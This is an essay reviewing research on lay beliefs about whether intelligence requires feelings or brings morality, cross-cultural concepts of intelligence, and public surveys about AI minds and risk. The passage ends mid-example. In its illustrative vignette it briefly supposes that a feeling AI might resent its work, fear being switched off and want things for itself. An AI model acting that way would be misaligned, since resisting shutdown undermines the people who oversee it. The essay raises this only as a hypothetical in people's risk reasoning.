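# Lay beliefs about intelligence, feeling and morality, and how they shape the perception of AI risk

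## The beliefs in question and how they could affect worry about AI

People who have never studied psychology still have views about what intelligence is and what other traits come with it. Some think that only something that can feel is really intelligent. Some expect a more intelligent agent to be more moral. Psychologists have long studied how people think about the minds of other people, animals and gods. More recently, they and opinion researchers have studied how people think about artificial intelligence, where such views may affect how much danger people see in machines that can plan, write and act.

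A lay theory is a belief about how something works, often unspoken, held by people who are not specialists in it. Proverbs express many of these theories. The encyclopedia entry *Lay Theories* gives the example of the old dog that cannot learn new tricks, which implies that people's traits are fixed. *The Science of Lay Theories* (Zedelius, Müller and Schooler, 2017) brings together research on the subject. In the foreword, the psychologist Carol Dweck recalls that she came to study lay theories after noticing that children of roughly equal ability reacted very differently to failure, some blaming their ability and others their effort or strategy. The difference came from what the children believed about intelligence. Those who thought it was fixed chose different goals and explained their setbacks differently from those who thought it could grow.

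*Emotion beliefs* (Kisley, Shulkin and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief about emotion as a statement that a person considers true or likely to be true, as distinct from liking or wanting something. By the same standard, "a machine that cannot feel cannot really think" is a lay theory, while "AI frightens me" is not. Kisley and colleagues also point out that nearly all questionnaires capture only beliefs that people can reflect on and report. Beliefs that guide behavior without reaching awareness are much harder to measure, which is a limitation here because the beliefs in question are often unspoken.

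### Two beliefs that are easy to confuse

The requirement belief is that nothing is really intelligent unless it also has feelings or a conscience. The moral inference is the step from "this agent is more intelligent" to "this agent is more moral". Both link intelligence to feeling or morality, but the requirement belief sets a condition for counting as intelligent at all, whereas the moral inference compares agents that already count as intelligent.

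A person can hold the requirement belief without making the moral inference, and vice versa. For example, a woman might think that chess programs and chatbots aren't really intelligent because they feel nothing. But she has known several brilliant and cruel people, so she rejects the inference that intelligence makes someone good. Her brother might make only the moral inference. He thinks the chess program is intelligent whether or not it feels anything, and he thinks right and wrong can be worked out by reasoning, so a better reasoner will more often see what is right and do it.

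The beliefs are most similar when intelligence is thought to require a conscience. If only beings with a conscience count as intelligent, then every intelligent being has at least some conscience. But it does not follow that more intelligence brings more conscience, because the requirement sets only a minimum.

A little survey evidence suggests that people treat machine consciousness and machine morality as separate ideas. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 286 participants rated two possibilities on a scale with a midpoint of 3. The average rating was 2.28 for a computer ever becoming conscious and 2.62 for a computer ever surpassing a human in moral intelligence. On average, participants doubted both but found moral superiority somewhat more plausible, which would be odd if they thought it depended on consciousness. These are group averages,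 though, so they don't show how any one participant combined the two ideas.

Whether either belief is true is a separate question. The main philosophical challenge to them is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

### How people perceive minds

The requirement belief is about intelligence in general. To apply it to a particular machine, a person must also decide which mental capacities that machine has. Psychologists call this mind perception, which means ascribing mental capacities to a person, animal or machine, whether or not it has them.

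*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) shaped the field. Until then, most researchers had assumed that people see things as simply having more or less mind. Gray and colleagues tested this with online surveys about 13 characters, including an infant, a grown man and woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a frog, a dog, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Respondents saw photos and short descriptions of the characters, chose one mental capacity to judge, such as the capacity to feel pain, and compared all 78 possible pairs of characters on it. Other surveys covered personal judgments, such as which character it would be more painful to harm. Respondents completed 2,399 surveys in total.

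The researchers averaged the scores for each character and looked for capacities that rose and fell together across characters. The 18 capacities fell into two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure, consciousness, joy and five others, and accounted for 88% of the variation. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, consisted of self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought, and accounted for 8%. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Respondents also thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and were more reluctant to harm characters with more experience (0.85).

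The method is the weak point. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2016), in *Varieties of experience*, observed that an analysis of averages for only 13 characters could hardly have found much more than one dimension. A deeper objection was that each survey dealt with a single capacity, so respondents compared the characters rather than considering how capacities belong together.

In their full reply, *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) asked participants to rate characters on 40 capacities, then looked at which capacities people tended to attribute together. In the first study, each participant rated either a beetle or a robot, chosen because people disagree about what such things can do. The second study repeated the first, and the third showed participants both characters side by side. In the fourth, 431 people each rated one of 21 entities, from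 a stapler to an adult human. All four studies found three groups of capacities, which the researchers called body (hunger, pain, tiredness), heart (guilt, pride, embarrassment, understanding how others feel) and mind (remembering, seeing, making choices, working toward a goal).

The two results are compatible. When Weisman and colleagues used the original method of comparing characters, they again found the dimensions of experience and agency. They suggest that people may use these two dimensions to sort beings and the three to understand what goes on within a single being.

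Studies relevant to beliefs about intelligence differ on whether people group morality with thinking or with feeling. Gray and colleagues found that "morality" belonged with planning and thought, while Weisman and colleagues found that "telling right from wrong" belonged with guilt and pride. In a later experiment with robots, *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, morality was again grouped with feeling. In *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016) had 500 Japanese adults rate seven targets on scales between opposite adjectives, and ratings for "intelligent" and "ethical" followed almost the same pattern. It seems that people don't consistently group morality with either thinking or feeling, or at least that the answer depends heavily on the method. These analyses also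 show only which capacities people ascribe together, and none shows that people hold the requirement belief, that one capacity *requires* another.

The studies agree much more about machines, which people credit with some thinking and very little feeling. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), 975 US adults rated 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, and judged ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 470 US adults without specialist knowledge in November 2024. On a seven-point scale, they gave language models, the systems behind chatbots, an average of 4.60 for cognitive capacities, which included "having intelligence", 1.75 for emotional ones and 1.12 for bodily ones. Many people therefore appear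 to call something fairly intelligent while denying that it feels, which seems to conflict with the requirement belief. But they may use the word "intelligence" loosely on a rating scale and more strictly when they stop to think about it. On the stricter question, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found that most of the US public thought an AI would need subjective experience (perceiving and feeling the world from a first-person point of view) to work as a therapist or a judge.

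### Measuring worry

Risk perception is how likely and how serious a person judges a danger to be, which may differ from the actual risk. Likelihood and seriousness can vary independently. For example, someone might think a machine takeover would be the worst thing that could happen but also think it impossible.

A survey can show whether people who ascribe feelings to AI worry more or less than others, but it cannot easily show why, since those people may also differ in age, religion or how often they use a chatbot. Vignette experiments are useful here because they randomly assign people to read different short descriptions and then ask everyone the same questions. Any difference in the groups' answers beyond sampling noise therefore comes from the descriptions. Chen and colleagues used the same method with short videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants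 who saw the companion video rated the models' emotional capacities at 2.15, against 1.62 in the other groups, though both ratings were near the bottom of the scale.

To compare results across studies with different scales, researchers often report the effect size *d*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

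Suppose one group rates the danger from an AI at 4.5 on average and another at 4.0, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Then *d* is 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A more intuitive measure is the chance that a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the lower one. By the formula in Pearson's *Cohen's d effect size calculator*, for ratings that follow a bell curve, that chance is about 56% for a small effect, 64% for a medium one and 71% for a large one, where 50% would mean no difference. Even with a large effect, then, the person from the less worried group would be the more worried of the two about 29% of the time.

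The labels should carry only modest weight. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, calls the thresholds arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same literature. That comparison can also mislead, because published effects tend to be too large. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 published effects from ordinary psychology studies with 93 from studies whose researchers had registered their plans before collecting data. The typical effect, expressed as a correlation, was 0.36 in the ordinary studies and 0.16 in the registered ones.

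### Three people and one machine

The three people below consider the same machine and differ only in their beliefs, to show how a belief about intelligence could make someone calmer or more alarmed about AI. They are invented, not taken from a published typology of the public, and their conclusions follow from their premises.

Imagine an AI system that runs a company's purchasing, writes its own software and negotiates with suppliers, all of it better than the staff who used to do the work.

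Ruth holds the requirement belief and is sure that machines cannot feel. She concludes that the system only imitates intelligence very well, and therefore that it is no threat. The first conclusion follows from her beliefs, but the second also requires her to assume that only real intelligence is dangerous. That assumption is the weakest point in her reasoning, because the system negotiates just as well whether or not she calls it intelligent. If she gives up the assumption, she may still worry, but about a mindless system making stupid mistakes with a great deal of money.

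Omar holds the same requirement belief, that intelligence requires feeling, but he is impressed by the system's performance and accepts that it is intelligent. He must therefore expect it to feel, which is Ruth's reasoning in the opposite direction. Whether this comforts him depends on what he thinks comes with feeling. If he thinks of conscience or sympathy, he may expect kindness and worry less. But a being that feels may also resent its work, fear being switched off and want things for itself. If Omar makes the moral inference as well, that will ease his worry. The public seems similarly uncertain. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 59% of US adults agreed that AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous than AI without it, but there was no consensus on whether it would behave more morally.

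Ingrid rejects the requirement belief, so she sees no contradiction in a system that is intelligent and feels nothing. She may regard it as a harmless tool with no grudges or ambitions, or as a ruthless agent that will pursue its targets without pity. Which view she takes depends on her beliefs about autonomy, the capacity to set one's own goals and act without being directed. If she thinks goals come only from feelings, the machine will seem inert to her, but if she thinks it can have goals without feelings, its lack of feeling will frighten her.

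The requirement belief doesn't by itself determine whether someone thinks this machine is dangerous. That also depends on what the person believes the machine is like. Ruth and Omar both hold the requirement belief but may reach very different conclusions about the danger, and Ingrid, who rejects it, may be as calm as Ruth.

Suppose a survey asks people only whether intelligence requires feeling and how worried they are about AI. If the sample contains enough calm Ruths and enough alarmed Omars, their answers may cancel out and leave a correlation close to zero, even though the belief affects how worried each person is. To detect that effect, researchers also have to ask what people think the machine has inside it.

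## What people in different societies count as intelligence

Both the requirement belief and the moral inference start from what people mean when they call each other intelligent. People have a reason to expect clever people to be decent if they consider helpfulness part of cleverness, but not if they think of cleverness as skill at puzzles. Psychologists who compare societies often conclude that African and Asian ideas of intelligence are more social and moral than Western ones. This is partly right, but the contrast is less clear-cut than it suggests, and part of it may come from translation.

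### From lists of behavior to factors

Many researchers study what people mean by intelligence by collecting examples, because definitions made up on the spot leave a lot out. They ask one group to list things that intelligent people do, and a second group to rate how typical each behavior is of an intelligent person. They then use a statistical method called factor analysis to look for behaviors whose ratings rise and fall together.

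Suppose four people rate four behaviors from 1 (extremely untypical of an ideally intelligent person) to 9 (extremely typical). The numbers are invented.

| Behavior | Ana | Ben | Carla | David | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons logically | 9 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Sees connections between ideas | 8 | 9 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Admits mistakes | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Considers other people's feelings | 9 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6.5 |

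Ana and Ben rate both reasoning behaviors highly, while Carla and David rate both lower, so the first two rows are strongly correlated (0.8). The last two rows are correlated even more strongly (0.97), because Ana and David rate both social behaviors highly and the others don't. The correlations between reasoning and social behaviors are all close to zero, so someone's ratings of the reasoning behaviors barely help predict their ratings of the social ones. A factor analysis would find two factors, which a researcher might call "reasoning" and "consideration". Real studies use a hundred behaviors or more, too many to spot the pattern by eye.

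On average, the raters in the example think that admitting mistakes is fairly typical of an intelligent person, even though it falls outside the reasoning factor. A separate social factor therefore doesn't mean that people exclude social behavior from intelligence.

The method has limits that matter for the two beliefs. Factors can only include behaviors that someone listed, and researchers choose the factors' names. People asked about an *ideally* intelligent person may also describe someone they admire, and so rate kindness highly as well as cleverness. And a trait can be typical of a category without being necessary for it, as flying is typical of birds though penguins can't fly. So a high rating for considerateness is weak evidence that people think a selfish person can't be intelligent.

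### The social side of the American concept

The American psychologist Robert Sternberg and three colleagues published an influential study of this kind in 1981. An earlier report on it, Sternberg's *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (1980), describes how the researchers approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains. They asked these people to list behaviors typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts on intelligence and a different group of laypeople then rated the behaviors, and the two groups largely agreed. In another experiment, laypeople read descriptions of fictitious people and judged their intelligence by much the same standards.

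*Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) lists three factors in the laypeople's ratings. Practical problem-solving included reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem. Verbal ability included speaking clearly and conversing well. Social competence included accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and showing interest in the world at large.

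Americans, too, gave intelligence a social side. Some of it borders on ethics, since admitting a mistake takes honesty and accepting other people takes tolerance. But interest in the world at large is closer to curiosity, so the factor as a whole hardly amounts to a moral sense. The researchers also asked how important each behavior was for *defining* intelligence, which comes closer to testing the requirement belief than asking what is typical. But they didn't ask whether a person who lacked the social behaviors altogether would still count as intelligent.

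### Taiwan and China

In 1997, Yang and Sternberg found five factors in Taiwanese Chinese ideas of intelligence. *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (Sternberg, 2002) presents them alongside the three American factors. One of the five was general cognitive ability. Interpersonal intelligence covered empathy and dealing with everyday matters, and intrapersonal intelligence covered having one's own philosophy of life and not showing off. The last two were intellectual self-assertion and intellectual self-effacement, which seem to concern when to show one's ability and when to hold it back.

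The Taiwanese list includes more about dealing with others and with oneself than the American one does. But empathy and modesty are about as close as it comes to morality, and none of its five factors is about obeying or doing right. *On Human Intelligence*, an overview of the field, contrasts these results with those of Chen (1994), whose Chinese respondents produced three purely cognitive factors: nonverbal reasoning, verbal reasoning and rote memory. It suggests that the results may differ because the studies sampled different Chinese populations, used different methods or took place at different times.

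The stronger claim, that Asian cultures make morality part of intelligence, relies heavily on religious and philosophical traditions. According to the review *Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence* (2014), an intelligent person in the Confucian tradition spends a lifetime building character to act rightly. In Buddhist thought, selfishness and bad temper hinder real knowledge. The Hindu and Buddhist term *buddhi*, which the review translates as intelligence, covers determination and mental effort as well as understanding and decision-making.

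Teachers have passed down these ideals, but ordinary people in Taipei or Delhi may not share them. According to the review, Chinese schools stopped teaching Confucianism after 1919, and it now survives mainly in everyday habits. The review's best evidence from living people is a study of Chinese, Malay and Indian mothers in Singapore, who counted appropriate behavior as part of intelligence, along with sociability and academic ability.

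### One word or several in Zambia and Kenya

Perhaps the clearest case of a concept of intelligence that includes morality comes from rural Zambia, where the psychologist Robert Serpell studied Chewa speakers. Clegg, Wen and Legare, in *Is non-conformity WEIRD?*, cite his finding that *nzelu*, the Chewa word closest to "intelligence", connotes both intellectual ability and dedication to social responsibility. If so, a quick but irresponsible child has less *nzelu*, whereas an English speaker would probably call the same child intelligent but badly behaved. Serpell also gave Chewa children cognitive tests adapted to local life, and their scores did not correlate with the adults' notions of intelligence. This fits the broader meaning of *nzelu*, but poor tests could also explain it.

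The Luo of western Kenya divide things up differently. Grigorenko, Geissler and colleagues (2001), in *The organisation of Luo conceptions of intelligence*, studied a single village and found that four words chiefly expressed the concept:

- *rieko*, knowledge and skills
- *luoro*, respect
- *winjo*, understanding how to handle real-life problems
- *paro*, initiative

The researchers had other children, teachers and adults in the community rate children on these qualities. The ratings suggested that the qualities formed two groups, cognitive competence and social-emotional competence. Only ratings of *rieko* were related to scores on Western ability tests and to school results in English and mathematics.

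Grigorenko and colleagues treat all four words, including the one for respect, as components of a single Luo concept of intelligence. But a language with separate words for skill and respect lets a speaker say that a child has plenty of one and little of the other, which is harder to say with *nzelu*. Luo speakers may value respect as highly as Chewa speakers value responsibility and still regard it as something that accompanies cleverness rather than as part of it. The ratings don't show which reading is right, since people would probably rate children on both qualities in either case.

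Whether researchers find morality in a society's idea of intelligence can depend on which word they translate. Among the Kokwet, also in Kenya, helpfulness and obedience are key components of *ngom*, which Clegg and colleagues translate as intelligence. According to *Cultural Perceptions of Human Intelligence*, however, people in western Kenya use *ngom* for children. For adults they use *utat*, which combines cleverness and inventiveness with wisdom and unselfishness. They also have *kwelat*, which means only sharpness and so has no moral component.

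### Is the obedient child the clever one?

Clegg and colleagues asked people to judge actual behavior rather than explain a word. They showed three short videos to 64 adults in Austin, Texas, and 64 on Tanna, an island in the South Pacific country of Vanuatu. In the first video, a woman made a necklace with pointless added steps, stretching the string out several times and touching each bead to her forehead before threading it. In the other two, a girl made the same necklace. One girl copied every step, while the other left out the pointless ones. The viewers then said which girl was smart, which was well-behaved, and why. Half of the viewers watched people from their own country, and half watched people from the other one.

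Their answers to "Which one is smart?" were as follows, with percentages rounded:

| Viewers | Girl who copied everything | Girl who left steps out | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanna adults, watching girls from Vanuatu | 88% | 13% | 0% |
| Tanna adults, watching American girls | 63% | 38% | 0% |
| Austin adults, watching American girls | 19% | 41% | 41% |
| Austin adults, watching girls from Vanuatu | 41% | 38% | 22% |

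The gap between Austin and Tanna is very large when adults judge children from their own group, and much smaller when they judge children from the other. In Austin, viewers who preferred the girl who left steps out praised her for thinking for herself. Viewers there also judged cleverness separately from good conduct. About 39% called this girl the smart one, but fewer than 5% called her the well-behaved one. On Tanna, 75% of adults chose the girl who copied every step as the smart one, and 83% chose her as the well-behaved one.

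In their explanations, people on Tanna often mentioned the girl's ability to watch an adult closely and copy what the adult did. This suggests that they valued copying as a practical skill, useful where children learn most things by watching, rather than considering obedience a part of intelligence. Clegg and colleagues mention a similar idea in Swazi, where the word for intelligence is closely associated with doing a task well after seeing someone else do it. Copying may count as a sign of intelligence because it takes attention and memory, whether or not it also shows good character.

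The gap was also partly due to sampling parents in Austin, where about 95% of them had probably attended college and the city's unofficial motto is "Keep Austin weird". When the researchers repeated the experiment online with 329 Americans from a wider range of backgrounds, about half chose the faithful copier as smart and only about a quarter chose the other girl, which gives little support to the idea that Americans prize nonconformity. Americans were still less likely than people on Tanna to call the copier smart, at every level of education. Part of this remaining difference may reflect how people respond to researchers, since many Americans refused to pick either girl and nobody on Tanna did.

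### Thinking and feeling in five cultures

Participants in these studies judged only human beings, who can both think and feel, so the results can't show how closely people connect the two. Asking about animals, objects and spirits avoids this problem. Weisman, whose American studies had found the groupings of body, heart and mind, did this in 2021 with a new team of psychologists and anthropologists in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They asked 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 whether things such as a rock, a cell phone, a beetle and a ghost could, for example, get hungry, remember things or feel love.

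In all five places, adults and children separated thinking from bodily sensation. In *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*, Weisman told Sloat that some people, for example, said a chicken could feel hunger and pain but did not say it could remember things. Adults in the United States, Thailand and China put emotions in a separate group, but adults in Ghana and Vanuatu did not. Adults in Ghana grouped love and pride more with thinking, while those in Vanuatu grouped happiness with thinking and pride with bodily sensation.

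Children were most like the adults around them in separating mind from body and least like them in where they placed emotions, according to UMass Amherst, the university of one of the anthropologists. The researchers infer that children may be predisposed to separate mind from body but have to learn what their society thinks about emotions. They also suggest that such differences might affect whether people fear or embrace AI, but the study did not test this.

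"Feeling" therefore covers at least two things that people may treat differently: sensations such as hunger and pain, and emotions such as love and pride. People in none of the five countries grouped hunger and pain with thought, so it would be a little surprising if people in any of them believed that a mind needs those sensations in order to reason. Love and pride are more closely associated with thought in some places than in others. A Ghanaian adult might more readily suppose than an American that whatever thinks also loves, though this is weaker than believing that a mind must love in order to think.

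The finding about emotions is also the less certain of the two. In *What the mind is*, a commentary on the study, Malle (2021) points out that its 23 capacities included nothing about morality or about understanding other people's thoughts and feelings. When earlier American studies included such capacities, these formed a strong group of their own, and emotions were grouped more closely with bodily experience. Malle suspects that thinking and emotion may have merged in Ghana and Vanuatu partly because the questions offered no moral capacities to contrast them with. How emotions are grouped also depends on which beings people are asked about. In *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, which asked Americans about infants and children, love and humor fell into one group and distress and frustration into another, a split with no obvious precedent in earlier work. Malle's point leaves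 a gap in the inference about morality, because the widest comparison of how people conceive of minds can't show whether they group conscience with thought or with feeling.

### How far the contrast between societies holds

According to Niu (2019), in *Intelligence in Worldwide Perspective*, people around the world share a core idea of intelligence that includes both cognitive and social-emotional competence, but people in Asia, Africa and South America emphasize the social, emotional and moral aspects more than people in Western Europe and North America do.

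The 2014 review disagrees about Africa, concluding that morality tends to be separate from intelligence in African and Western cultures and part of it only in Asian ones. Both sources drew on the Luo research, so the disagreement may be mostly about labels. The review classes respect and responsibility as social skills, but one could equally call them moral. It also acknowledges that relevant African studies are scarce. The evidence above suggests that social responsibility is part of the concept of intelligence among Chewa speakers and of the Kokwet idea of an intelligent child, but extending that to a continent of thousands of ethnic groups is a guess.

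The evidence on Americans is not much stronger. In Sternberg's 1985 study, the laypeople's list of behaviors came from 17 New Haven residents who had answered a newspaper advertisement, and 30 residents rated the behaviors. Much of the research is also decades old, and schooling has spread since then. Several of the comparisons are between villagers with little formal education and Americans with a lot of it, so some of the apparent difference between Africa and the West may be a difference between farming villages and university towns. The online experiment by Clegg and colleagues shows how far results can shift within a single country.

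Ideas of intelligence also vary within countries. In Nigeria, the Yoruba term *ogbon* means something like sensible behavior, which everyone is expected to show, while Igbo farmers put more weight on specific practical skills. Groups in rural Uganda also differed, and some disapproved of mental speed. In San Jose, California, a study of 359 parents found that conceptions of intelligence differed between ethnic groups. Children there did better at school the more closely their parents' conception matched their teachers'.

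Translation may account for some of the remaining difference. English speakers call someone "wise" who has both a good mind and good judgment about people, and they see the word as close in meaning to "intelligent". In the 1985 study, laypeople and most groups of professors saw intelligence as more similar to wisdom than to creativity. If *nzelu* or *utat* covers some of the meaning of both English words, comparing it with "intelligence" alone will make its speakers seem to think in more moral terms than Americans, even if both groups admire the same people. Ideas of wisdom seem to vary less. *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024) reports that people in every region studied judged wisdom on the same two dimensions, one reflective and one concerned with other people and their feelings, and that those they thought wisest were high on both.

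## Whether people think a machine needs feelings to be intelligent

Every intelligent person also has feelings, so people rarely have to decide whether feeling is part of intelligence until they judge a machine. Researchers have mostly studied the belief that intelligence requires feelings indirectly, by asking which jobs a machine could do without feelings, what people mean by "intelligence", and what kind of mind they see in the systems they use. The answers suggest that most Americans don't think a machine needs feelings to be intelligent in general, but many think it needs them for work that involves emotion or justice.

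### Which work seems to need feelings

The fullest evidence comes from Dreksler and colleagues, who put the same questions to 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. They told respondents that subjective experience covers both perceiving things and feeling pleasure or pain, then asked which of 13 tasks an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human. About half of each group answered this question. The table shows the share who thought each task required subjective experience.

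| Task | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Give people emotional support as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
| Decide fair sentences as a judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a book that captures the complexity of the human condition | 56% | 34% |
| Make a film that moves the viewer to tears and laughter | 51% | 30% |
| Compose music that evokes specific, complex emotions | 46% | 27% |
| Teach, grade and guide students | 38% | 23% |
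| Help run a political campaign | 33% | 20% |
| Develop an important new scientific theory | 31% | 25% |
| Pass for a human in an online chat | 31% | 21% |
| Make a blockbuster film | 27% | 19% |
| Write a best-selling novel | 26% | 16% |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 24% | 13% |
| Accumulate vast wealth through financial decisions | 20% | 10% |

Most of the public thought that an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist, act as a judge or write a complex book. Just over half thought the same about making a moving film, but that result is too close to an even split to establish a majority. Among researchers, this view had no majority for any task. Even for the therapist, 52% said that an AI could manage without subjective experience.

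Some of the tasks involve the same kind of product and differ only in what counts as success. A song can reach the Top 40 or evoke particular emotions, a novel can sell well or make readers feel deeply for its characters, and a film can fill cinemas or make people cry. About a quarter of the public thought that the AI needed experience when success meant sales, compared with about half when it meant moving the audience. Among the researchers, the share rose from 13–19% to 27–34%. Writing a best-seller and writing a profound book presumably both take a lot of intelligence, so people seem to have been thinking about the emotions involved rather than how clever the author had to be.

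The judge fits this pattern less well. The question described the job as making fair decisions about sentences and didn't mention emotion, yet only the therapist scored higher. Perhaps people think a fair sentence requires mercy, or some idea of what prison is like. That would be close to the belief that intelligence needs a conscience. But respondents didn't explain their choices, and some may simply have disliked the idea of a machine sending people to prison.

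The other end of the table lists several abilities that would make an AI powerful. More than 60% of the public said that an AI could develop a scientific theory, help run a political campaign or pass for a human online without experiencing anything, and 75% said the same about becoming very rich. Most people, then, don't see a lack of feeling as an obstacle to an AI gaining knowledge, money or influence. The public and the researchers differed only slightly on scientific theories, and that difference could be due to chance.

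People can also believe that a task requires feelings without believing that intelligence does. A violinist needs hands, but nobody thinks hands are part of musical understanding. In the same way, someone might think a therapist has to have suffered a little and still call an unfeeling machine intelligent.

### Intelligence now, emotions perhaps never

Earlier in the survey, Dreksler and colleagues asked about intelligence itself. For each of eight capacities, respondents gave the earliest year in which they thought some AI system would more likely than not have it. They could choose 2024, 2034, "2100 or later" or "never". The table covers six of the eight.

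| Capacity | Public: already in 2024 | Public: never | Researchers: already in 2024 | Researchers: never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 59% | 6% | 40% | 1% |
| Perception and awareness | 25% | 18% | 41% | 2% |
| Subjective experience | 18% | 24% | 17% | 12% |
| Self-awareness | 11% | 31% | 8% | 14% |
| Positive and negative states, such as pleasure and pain | 6% | 47% | 11% | 21% |
| Emotions | 5% | 52% | 6% | 26% |

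The same people answered every question, so if 59% of the public thought AI was already intelligent and only 5% thought it had emotions, at least 54% must have thought it was intelligent without having emotions. By the same reasoning, at least 45% expected AI to be intelligent at some point but never to have emotions. None of these people can consistently believe that intelligence requires emotions.

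This survey is the best evidence that only a minority of people in the United States believe intelligence in general requires feelings, but the result depends on how the researchers defined intelligence. They told respondents that it meant being capable of achieving goals in a wide variety of environments, which leaves out feelings. Someone who believes *real* intelligence requires feelings could accept that definition for the survey and still use the word differently in everyday life.

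Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by asking people about their own use of the word, though they asked only researchers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, 303 researchers in fields such as language technology, machine learning and neuroscience chose which of 13 criteria were relevant to what they called intelligence. More than 80% chose reasoning, adaptability, and generalization (coping with new kinds of data and situations). Consciousness ranked second to last at 35%, ahead of having a body at 23%.

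A relevant criterion isn't necessarily a required one, so the share of these researchers who think that intelligence requires consciousness is probably below 35%. The list didn't include emotion, but 35 people added criteria of their own when invited to, and social and emotional traits came up repeatedly. One respondent said they had answered with a "weak intelligence" in mind, which needs abstract reasoning but no consciousness. That suggests a second, stronger sense of the word in which consciousness might matter. Other respondents may also have had two senses in mind without saying so.

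Only 29% of this group agreed that current systems based on language models were intelligent. Many doubted the systems' abilities, and for each of the three most popular criteria, between 54% and 59% thought the systems lacked it. These doubts concern the models of two years ago, and models have since become much better at reasoning. Doubts about ability are a weaker explanation for why more respondents picked ants than chatbots when asked which things on a list were intelligent, since few people think of ants as logical. Some people may treat being alive as a sign of intelligence even if they don't name it as a criterion.

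### Reason for machines, emotion for people

People seem to see a machine without feelings as a good reasoner, which suggests they don't think reasoning depends on feeling. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) reports an experiment in which 100 online participants rated how either "a typical person" or "AI" makes decisions, on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). The average was 4.33 for the person and 8.35 for AI, a difference (*d* of about 3.3) roughly four times what psychologists conventionally call a large effect.

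A single scale with feeling at one end and reason at the other makes people treat the two as opposites. In a second experiment, another 101 participants therefore rated reliance on reason and reliance on feeling separately, for both a typical person and an AI. They rated the AI's reliance on reason 5.78 points above its reliance on feeling, and the person's reliance on feeling 1.68 points above their reliance on reason. The single scale therefore doesn't fully explain the contrast. However, participants had to interpret the word "AI" for themselves, and they may have pictured anything from a chess computer to a chatbot.

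The same belief may affect how people treat a machine. In a third experiment, 626 people played one round of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Every participant was offered 10 cents out of a dollar, supposedly by another participant or by an AI. A player who cared only about money would accept 10 cents, but people often reject such offers because they are unfair. In this experiment, 49% accepted the offer from the AI and 37% accepted the one from a person.

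Participants who saw the other player as more driven by reason were more likely to accept its offer, which fits the idea that they responded rationally to an opponent they saw as rational. But they described the other player only after making their choice, so they may have adjusted the description to justify it. They may also have accepted the AI's offers because they felt that a machine has no duty to be fair, or that there's no point in punishing one. The contrast between reason and feeling was also weaker in the game, where participants rated the AI's reliance on reason only 1.27 points above its reliance on feeling, perhaps because they were judging a particular greedy offer rather than AI in general.

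These results are evidence against the idea that people think a machine needs feelings to *reason*. People who see feeling as opposed to reason may even expect a machine to reason better because it feels nothing. But reasoning well is only part of what many people mean by intelligence. A person can think a machine's logic is flawless and still think it fails to understand a grieving client. This would explain why the public sees AI as rational but doesn't trust an AI without feelings to be a therapist.

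### How much mind people see in today's systems

If people believe that intelligence requires feelings, whether they reject a machine's intelligence depends on whether they think the machine has feelings. Estimates of the share of people who think machines have feelings range from about one in twenty to two in three.

*Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) reports that about two thirds of its US participants ascribed at least some capacity for experience to ChatGPT, the highest figure among these surveys. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2023 one in five adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. Its data come from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research organization, runs with nationally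 representative samples of US adults. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, 5% thought that AI already had emotions.

Much of this spread comes from how researchers count. Colombatto and Fleming used a scale from 1 to 100, and their two thirds includes everyone who chose a point above the lowest. On questions with the answers "yes", "no" and "not sure", the AIMS researchers counted only those who said "yes", as a share of all respondents (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Someone who faintly suspects that ChatGPT might feel something would probably be counted in Colombatto and Fleming's two thirds but not in the one in five that AIMS found.

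Suppose ten people give the following chances that today's AI has subjective experience. The numbers are invented.

0%, 0%, 0%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 60%, 80%

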